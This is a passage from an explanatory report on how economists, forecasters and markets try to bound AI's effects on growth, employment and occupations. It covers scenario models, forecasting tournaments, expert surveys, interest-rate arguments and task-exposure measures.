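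Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers weak links the main reason economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do. In the version of the model Coey discussed, output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest scenario Jones presented had annual growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor still expected at least 30 per cent, because of earlier automation, and objected to the model's fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do treat every task as something people have always done. For example, tilling the soil is the same task whether a farmer uses a hand tool, an ox or a tractor with satellite navigation. This keeps the model manageable but excludes the possibility that people will stop needing a scarce task.

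A ceiling from weak links depends on the assumption that some tasks will stay beyond the reach of machines, which no economic data can establish. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (e) is 0.5 and workers do not move between tasks, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent lifts the ceiling from ten times present output to 100 times, and the ceiling disappears if machines can do every task.

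### Ideas that produce more ideas

Growth is fastest in the models where AI also automates research. In most theories of long-run growth, people produce new ideas and those ideas make everyone more productive, but ideas get harder to find. With the figures Korinek and colleagues use, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise the stock of useful ideas by only about 27 per cent.

Suppose AI did all the research, and better ideas made the AI researchers better in the same proportion. After a doubling of effort, the 27 per cent improvement would act like extra research and add a further improvement of about 9 per cent, then 3 per cent and so on, levelling off at a total of about 45 per cent. The loop would explode only if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the quality of the researchers. But the 27 per cent describes research across the whole economy, and research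 on AI software might pay off much better.

The loop becomes more powerful if machines can also build more machines. Binder calculated that industry could then double in about a year, assuming fixed technology. Better technology would let the machines multiply faster, which would raise the growth rate and not just the level of output. If the growing economy also pays for more machine researchers, technology keeps improving and growth keeps speeding up.

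Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out the conditions under which machine intelligence could cause explosive growth in a 2019 chapter that many later models build on. Depending on the assumptions, growth rates may rise without limit while output stays finite at every date, or output may become infinite by a particular date. They also showed how a few essential tasks that machines cannot do could keep growth moderate.

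Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth and put the chance of it happening by 2100 at about 50 per cent, if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They acknowledged that regulation, physical limits or difficulties in controlling AI might prevent it. Erdil later worked with others on GATE, an Epoch AI model that simulates how AI investment and economic growth affect each other. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting rise in output pays for further investment.

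Growth in these models has no upper limit unless the modeller adds something that runs out, such as the energy or chips discussed earlier. The models are most useful for identifying what would have to be true for growth to explode.

The economist William Nordhaus used this kind of model in 2015 to design tests of whether an explosion in growth had begun. If computing were replacing scarcer inputs, productivity growth should keep rising, capital's share of income should climb towards 100 per cent, and computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

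More recent evidence gives little reason to change that verdict for the years it covers. AI's measured effect on productivity has been small, and the falling share of income that goes to computers suggests that they have not been replacing scarcer inputs on a large scale. But these tests detect an explosion only after it has started to affect the national accounts. If most of the acceleration comes when machines take over the last few tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster case, the tests could stay negative until very late.

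### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues set out to express both modest and dramatic views in one model of the US economy. They divide workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62 per cent of employment, do cognitive work that AI can affect directly. Builders, cleaners, drivers and others do work that it cannot. The model then needs five main inputs:

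- the share of all work within AI's reach;
- the share of that work for which people actually use AI;
- the gain in productivity when they do;
- how often AI replaces the worker instead of assisting;
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one that AI takes over.

Other inputs describe how easily people who lose cognitive jobs find work in the other group and how quickly wages adjust. All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 readings for AI's reach and use. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values by judgement, with some guidance from past research. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions.

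| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
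| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, TFP is 0.7 per cent higher by 2030, so Acemoglu's ten-year gain arrives in about half the time. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows more than three times as fast as it did in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. AI's share of all work would have to rise more than 20-fold in three and a half years, from 1.4 to 30 per cent, compared with about threefold in the modest scenario.

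One of the two particularly uncertain inputs behind these results is how fast the economy can add computers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, if capital is very slow to respond, GDP ends up 21 per cent higher than it would be without AI and the average wage falls by 9 per cent. If investors instead supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return, GDP ends up 43 per cent higher and the average wage rises by 30 per cent. Bounding the effect on wages therefore requires a good estimate of this input, which Korinek and colleagues note is neither measured nor part of the scenarios.

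The model's results also depend on how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust. If they adjust at once, these workers earn 42 per cent less than they would without AI, but hardly any extra workers lose their jobs. If wages barely move, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP is about 30 to 37 per cent higher in either case. The model therefore gives a narrower range for output than for the effects on any group of people.

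The scenarios also differ in who gains. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 per cent less, while other workers' wages rise by a third because their labour has become relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring the cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, which is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

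The 15.4 per cent figure is not an upper limit, because the model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030, and does not let new ideas improve AI itself. Research therefore adds very little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. If AI does speed up its own development, as METR thought was probably happening at Anthropic, the modeller has to choose larger inputs to account for it. Other omissions tend to make the figure too high. For example, the model has no recession in which unemployed workers spend less and other firms lose business.

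Anthropic sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in the subject. Its *What will our economic future look like?*, the page for an online version of the model, describes the work as part of a commitment to a transition that benefits society, including workers. Korinek heads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). It is hard to say which results the company would prefer, because a scenario with 15 per cent growth could attract investors and one with mass unemployment could attract regulators. The paper gives the equations and the online version lets anyone enter other values, so readers do not have to take the inputs on trust.

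Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the model separately on each complete set of answers. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 per cent. These results are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how the economy will change, since about 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time on work that suits it.

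### Conditional limits

The next table lists the main estimates, and its last column gives the reasons they differ so much. The figures are not directly comparable because they use different measures and periods.

| Source | Estimated effect | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years | AI profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks and saves 14.4% of their cost |
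| OECD economists | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Industries that use little AI hold back the rest |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth up 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | Firms can profitably automate many more tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | Growth up 1.5 points a year | AI replaces 7% of US employment and assists 63% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 | Weak links persist and automation continues as before |
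| Jones and Tonetti, break with the past | Infinite income around 2060 | The whole economy improves like the computer industry |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Growth of 2.4% in 2030 | People do 4% of work with AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Growth of 5.4% in 2030 | People and machines do 12% of work with AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Growth of 15.4% in 2030 | AI is involved in 30% of work and usually replaces the worker |

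These bounds are conditional. If AI's share of all work stays below 4 per cent until 2030 and it raises productivity on that work by no more than 35 per cent, the model of Korinek and colleagues implies that it will add less than half a percentage point to growth that year. A finance ministry could use that limit and check every few months whether the conditions still hold. The models do not estimate how likely they are to hold. Charles Jones is also an author of three of the models discussed here, and Korinek of two of the estimates, so the repeated appearance of weak links should not be counted as several independent findings.

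Economists can already measure some of the inputs. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and in late 2025 about 18 per cent did. Those firms had 32 per cent of employees, so larger firms had adopted AI faster. These figures overstate AI's share of the work, because a firm counts as a user even if it applies AI to only a few tasks. Records from AI companies add some detail about how AI is used. In about half of the conversations on Claude's website, and three-quarters of the requests that come through other companies' software, users hand over a whole task instead of asking for assistance.

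The gain on each task is harder to measure. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35 to 57 per cent, based on trials and on experience at leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks studied. Trials probably measure a firm's gain better, since someone who finishes a draft in a fifth of the time may still spend an hour checking it. The choice between these estimates would change the result far more than most of the model's refinements.

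Nobody can yet measure how easily firms would replace one task with another if some became far cheaper, or how many new jobs AI would create for people. Data on current use also can't show whether some tasks will always need a person. These unknowns matter little in the modest scenario, but they largely determine whether long-run growth has a limit.

Measuring the inputs may soon narrow the range for 2030. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities rise, how fast firms adopt them and how much more productive those firms become. But the scenarios differ very little before the end of 2027, and a recession or another shock could hide the early signs. Korinek and colleagues cannot yet rule out any of the three scenarios.

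Even an accurate limit on GDP would miss much of the effect on society. GDP counts what people pay for, so a family that uses a chatbot to prepare its tax return instead of hiring an accountant lowers GDP slightly, even if the return is just as good. The model of Korinek and colleagues assigns no value to such use at home. GDP can also overstate the benefits. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Hollow Economy", in which machines produce a great deal that looks right but that nobody has properly checked, so measured output rises while its real usefulness falls.

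GDP growth is also a poor guide to possible damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Growth can speed up greatly only after almost all the economy's essential tasks are automated, but an attacker needs to break only one of them. Using AI to hack the financial system could therefore do enormous harm while AI was still adding less than half a percentage point to growth.

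## Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and markets

Some of the most important inputs to economic models, such as whether certain tasks will always need a person, are matters of judgement. Forecasters can also skip the model and ask many people how large an effect they expect and how sure they are. Their answers give a probability interval without a precedent or an equation, because each person can weigh whatever evidence seems relevant. Trust in the interval should depend on how well such people have judged similar questions before.

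### How judgements are scored and combined

A forecasting question needs an answer that anyone could look up later. "Will the US economy grow by more than 4 per cent in 2030?" meets this requirement, while "Will AI transform society?" is too vague. Participants answer yes-or-no questions with a probability and usually answer questions about quantities with percentiles. A person's 10th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling below, so the range from their 10th to their 90th percentile should contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time.

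Once the answer is known, the organiser can score each forecast. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event 80 per cent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. Exaggeration does not pay. If a forecaster really believes the chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

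Organisers often combine the answers by taking the median. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 3 per cent and the average is about 10. Using the median limits the effect of careless answers, but the result also does not reflect how alarmed the fifth person is. It would still be 3 per cent if that person had said 6.

Forecasters' scores mean little until they cover many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 2 per cent chance, and none happens. The forecaster looks well calibrated, but if each event really had a 10 per cent chance, there was still a 12 per cent chance that none would happen. A forecast of an event that can happen only once, decades from now, cannot be scored until it is too late to use the score.

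In discussing the arrival of AGI, Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. There are no data on whether AI researchers' technical knowledge matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The researchers have no proven forecasting skill, and the superforecasters, who showed theirs mostly on short-run questions about world politics, lack the technical knowledge.

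### The tournament of 2022

The best available test of such people on AI is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

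| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

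Both groups expected too little progress, especially the superforecasters. The four results should not count as four separate mistakes, because language models improved in all four areas together. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed a small fraction of what either group had forecast.

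Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

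The "no change" rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Such a rule would score well every year until AI transformed society, and would then fail on the most important question. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can put an upper limit on the effects of AI.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views to trust, but people's accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate with how worried they were about catastrophe by 2100. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

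### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed mostly came close to the actual AI test scores for 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2 per cent when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Their largest error on a test was for Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, where they expected 62 per cent and the result was 82.

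This does not show that they were better forecasters than the tournament participants. They forecast only one year ahead and had seen about two more years of progress. They were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory, and they erred in both directions. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half and gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

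Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in the short run as those who expected them later. In the tournament, too, short-run accuracy was similar across views of the long run. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, expect slow transformation but quickly rising test scores, so accurate forecasts of test scores cannot settle the disagreement.

### A panel that answers every month

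The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month it asks computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies new questions. Superforecasters and members of the public answer them too. One question is how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

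According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts in April and May 2026 put the chance of level 8 at 35 per cent, level 9 at 24 per cent and level 10 at 11 per cent. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a level and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a level.

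The scale has no unit, so these answers do not bound any measurable effect. Electricity is a level 8 technology, so an economist who expects AI to add only half a percentage point to yearly growth, as electricity perhaps did at its peak, could choose level 8. The examples are also open to interpretation, since LEAP's organisers have illustrated level 9 with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as well as agriculture, and a respondent could place AI above one of these and below another.

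LEAP avoids a vague question about AGI by the unusual method of asking whether more than half its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance that it would come by 2039. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

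On shorter-term questions, progress quickly outpaced the panel's forecasts. The panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, a stricter standard than the usual 50 per cent. The median expert expected the longest horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert also gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Naam's reconstructed figure for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Even if that figure is three times too high, the horizon reached eight hours about four years early.

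### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are a small set of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less.

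In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Volunteers who maintain the proof checker Lean confirmed that the proof is correct. The majority of experts were therefore right that it would happen, but such an early date is harder to reconcile with their forecast. If the 60 per cent had been spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, each year would have had a chance of about 4 per cent, and the chance of a solution by the end of 2026 would have been less than one in ten. Most experts presumably expected AI to improve over the period, which would make a solution in the early years less likely still.

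A forecast made much closer to the event was no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduced the predictions on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. In July they were for a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they were for about 2035. Many users rarely update their answers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that, but Mowshowitz thought they expected it nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05 per cent.

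Alpöge's account of the steps towards the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A panel that answers once a month would have had at most two chances to notice a change.

A betting market on P versus NP, another prize problem, reacted just as abruptly. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In about a week, the market's implied chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction. Anyone using the old price as a bound would have had to abandon it within days.

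The forecasts for the Olympiad, METR's horizon and the Riemann hypothesis all underestimated AI. A single miss would not discredit the method, since events with a one in ten chance do happen, but these three were all in the same direction. Anyone using expert opinion to bound what AI will be able to do should therefore set the upper bound higher than the experts do. These misses don't show that the same experts underestimate AI's effect on the economy, where far fewer forecasts have been tested.

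### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues carried out the most detailed survey of expectations about AI's economic effects between October 2025 and February 2026. They separated what respondents thought AI would be able to do from what they thought it would do to the US economy. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions. They first divided 100 per cent between three descriptions of AI in 2030:

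- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. Robotic taxis can drive anywhere that people can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

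In these scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can match people on both cost and reliability. The scenarios describe capability, so a respondent can believe in the rapid one and still expect firms to adopt AI slowly. Economists gave the slow scenario 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. By autumn 2026, the best systems could do about half of METR's week-long tasks, so the 39 per cent for the slow scenario now looks high, at least for software.

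The next table gives each group's median forecasts for average annual growth. The first two growth columns cover 2025 to 2029, and the last covers 2045 to 2049.

| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
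| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 per cent is about half a percentage point above most official and private forecasts. They expected growth to be only 0.8 points higher even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. In their written explanations, they cited the long delays seen with electricity and computers, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10 per cent or more because none has done so, but the same argument would have ruled out modern growth in 1700.

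The forecast to 2030 is less informative than it looks because it is a five-year average, and AI that became extremely capable only in 2029 would have little time to affect it. Four years of 2.5 per cent growth followed by one of 10 per cent average 4 per cent. The forecast for the late 2040s avoids this problem because firms would have had some fifteen years to adopt the technology. The economists still expected growth of 3.5 per cent. Karger and colleagues note that the United States last exceeded that rate over a whole decade between 1992 and 2001.

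They expected larger changes in employment. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6 to 55 per cent by 2050, and AI accounts for roughly half the fall, or about 10 million jobs. They were very uncertain about this forecast, and gave a one in ten chance that the share would fall below 45.5 per cent. Even if growth could be bounded, the number of people in work would therefore be far less certain.

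The survey also has weaknesses. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed it, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the list of especially well-known ones. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations but could not reward accuracy, since the results will not be known for years. They also displayed past data prominently next to the questions, which they acknowledge may have pulled forecasts towards the historical rate.

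### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In 2025, Cunningham argued from published forecasts that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the economists' forecasts. They found four components for growth to 2030.

| Component | Share of variance |
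|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects was therefore more than fifty times as important as disagreement about the pace of AI. The raw forecasts also show this. Among economists told to assume rapid progress, the middle half of growth forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a range twice the 0.8 points that rapid progress added to the median. When LEAP put some of the same questions to another panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, up from 10, but still expected growth of 2.5 per cent.

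The figure of 0.3 per cent probably understates how much the pace of AI matters. The survey did not collect full ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios separately, so the analysis merges them. Two economists who disagree about which of those will occur then appear to disagree about economics. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. And the survey included few people with extreme views about AI, whose forecasts account for much of the variety that Cunningham described.

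Capping extreme answers has a similar effect. Before pooling the forecasts, the researchers counted any growth rate above 10 per cent as 10 per cent, so that a few very high answers would not dominate the variance. The cap hardly affects medians, but it can lower averages. If a forecaster sees a nine in ten chance of 3 per cent growth and a one in ten chance of 30 per cent, the average is 5.7 per cent without the cap and 3.7 per cent with it.

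Many of the AI experts gave forecasts that the cap would cut off. For the late 2040s with rapid progress, a quarter of them gave a central growth forecast of 10 per cent or more, and a quarter thought there was at least a one in ten chance of growth above 15.9 per cent. Because very fast growth is most likely in the rapid scenario, capping it also makes the scenarios look more alike. The pooled figures therefore summarise the middle of expert opinion fairly well but are a poor guide to its upper end, which matters most for finding an upper bound.

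### What interest rates could reveal

Surveys have the drawback that respondents lose nothing by being wrong. Investors do, and the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have argued that their expectations about AI should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in thirty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have little reason to save. In the standard theory,

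real interest rate ≈ impatience + a × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where a measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If a is 1, then an economy that everyone expects to grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 would have interest rates about 8 points higher.

An advantage of this test is that both a very good and a very bad outcome push rates in the same direction. It also uses prices with no special link to the AI industry. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes, expectations about the technology should affect even US Treasury bonds. When Chow and his co-authors wrote, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. This suggested to them that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong. They developed the theory further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

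The same theory shows how little a low rate can exclude. Suppose investors see a probability p that AI will soon bring either explosive growth or extinction. In those cases, a bond that pays out in T years is worth almost nothing to its owner, who will be either extremely rich or dead. The bond therefore loses at most a fraction p of its price, and its yearly interest rate rises by at most

−ln(1 − p) / T

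The interest rate on a thirty-year bond would rise by 7.7 percentage points if investors thought a transformation had a 90 per cent chance of happening, by 2.3 points if they thought it had a 50 per cent chance, and by 0.7 points if they thought it had a 20 per cent chance. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation. They cannot rule out that investors see a 20 per cent chance, because government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can easily move rates by 0.7 points.

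Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to this theory on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would be worth less to people in a rich future. But if AI made it possible to buy something new, such as twenty more years of health, people might save more to afford it, and rates could fall. Other critics doubt that people who fear extinction borrow and spend. Someone with a family may prefer to plan for everyone surviving, since the plan only matters if they do.

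Investors may also be wrong. They have money at stake, but so did the traders who gave P versus NP a 5 per cent chance one week and more than 50 per cent the next. Long-term bets are also unattractive because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, they tie up a trader's money until somebody can settle them. They add that wealthy participants can more easily move the price when few others are trading.

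### How far to trust each signal

Sarma and colleagues rated six kinds of evidence about when AGI will arrive and what it will do. They rated each for consistency and independence, and they stress that the ratings do not measure how accurately it predicts a date.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it |
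| Investment by companies | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts of AGI moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are not representative |
| Steady gains from more computing and data | Medium | The relationship may break with new methods or new tests |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of growth and employment | Low | Disciplines disagree and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

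The ratings fall as the evidence gets closer to what a government wants to know. Computing power is easy to count, but it is only an input. The effect on growth and employment gets the lowest rating.

The third "high" rating seems generous. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But the forecasters use the same new models and read each other's work, so their agreement is less independent than it appears. RAND's researchers acknowledge a related problem with the investment signal. The companies that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, and they may be spending partly because they fear a competitor will get there first.

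### What a spread of opinion can bound

A range of expert answers describes what experts believe, and it can be treated as a bound on events only if past ranges of the same kind have usually contained the outcome. Forecasts of test scores a year ahead now have some record of this kind, which a forecaster could use to work out how much wider the range should be. No such record exists for forecasts of economic growth with AI that surpasses people at most tasks, so the economists' range of 1 to 7 per cent for the late 2040s in that scenario might be too wide or far too narrow.

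Even taken at face value, the 7 per cent is a median 90th percentile, not a ceiling, so a typical economist sees a one in ten chance of growth above it. A finance ministry could reasonably use the range to plan ordinary budgets, but not to dismiss the possibility of 15 per cent growth, which some respondents took seriously.

Disagreement among forecasters sets a lower limit on how uncertain an outsider should be. If equally well-informed people put the chance of something at 30 and at 81 per cent, and nobody can show which of them judges such questions better, an outsider has no good reason to be confident of either figure. Forecasters can also agree and be wrong, so their agreement does not set an upper limit on that uncertainty. For example, the superforecasters of 2022 mostly agreed that a gold medal at the Olympiad was years away, but they were wrong.

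## Predicting which parts of life will change

A finance ministry may be content with a range for economic growth, but a training college needs to know which occupations AI will change. Researchers usually approach this question by measuring exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could take over or speed up.

### How exposure measures work

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks people do in each occupation. Researchers rate what AI could do with each task and add up the ratings for each job. They then combine these totals across jobs, giving more weight to jobs that employ more people.

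The best-known measure for language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Other tasks would reach that standard only with extra software built around the model. Human annotators rated the tasks, and so did OpenAI's model GPT-4. One version of the measure gives the second kind of task half weight:

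exposure of a job = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

Suppose a town has 60 clerks and 40 gardeners, and each job consists of ten equal tasks. A clerk has four directly exposed tasks and four that are exposed only with extra software, which count half, so the job's exposure is (4 + 2)/10, or 60 per cent. A gardener has one of each, which gives 15 per cent. The average across all 100 workers is 42 per cent. A newspaper could accurately report that 42 per cent of the town's work is exposed, that 60 per cent of its workers have at least half their work exposed, or that every worker has at least a tenth exposed.

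Eloundou and her colleagues' own headline figures vary in the same way. About 80 per cent of US workers could see language models affect at least a tenth of their tasks, but only about 19 per cent could see them affect half or more. (Acemoglu took his figure of 20 per cent of tasks exposed to AI from this study.)

### Two estimates, ten years apart

An older and more famous estimate, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), is that about 47 per cent of US employment was at risk from computers. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations instead of separate tasks. With help from machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used those examples in a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. The model relied on O*NET's ratings of traits they thought would be hard to automate, such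 as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent, which Frey and Osborne suggested could be automated over perhaps a decade or two.

Rating whole occupations instead of individual workers' tasks makes a large difference to the estimate, because two people with the same job title may do quite different work. An OECD estimate based on the tasks that workers reported doing put only about 9 per cent of US jobs at risk, according to emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017), which compared it with one that rated whole occupations.

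By the middle of the 2020s, US employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what computers could do, not how many new jobs would appear. Their ranking of occupations is easier to check, and it has held up badly. They gave software developers about a 4 per cent chance of automation and mathematicians about 5, compared with 79 per cent for drivers of heavy lorries. But software developers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, and Mowshowitz reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People still drive nearly all lorries. Frey and Osborne had assumed that original thinking would protect a job, which seemed reasonable before language models could write.

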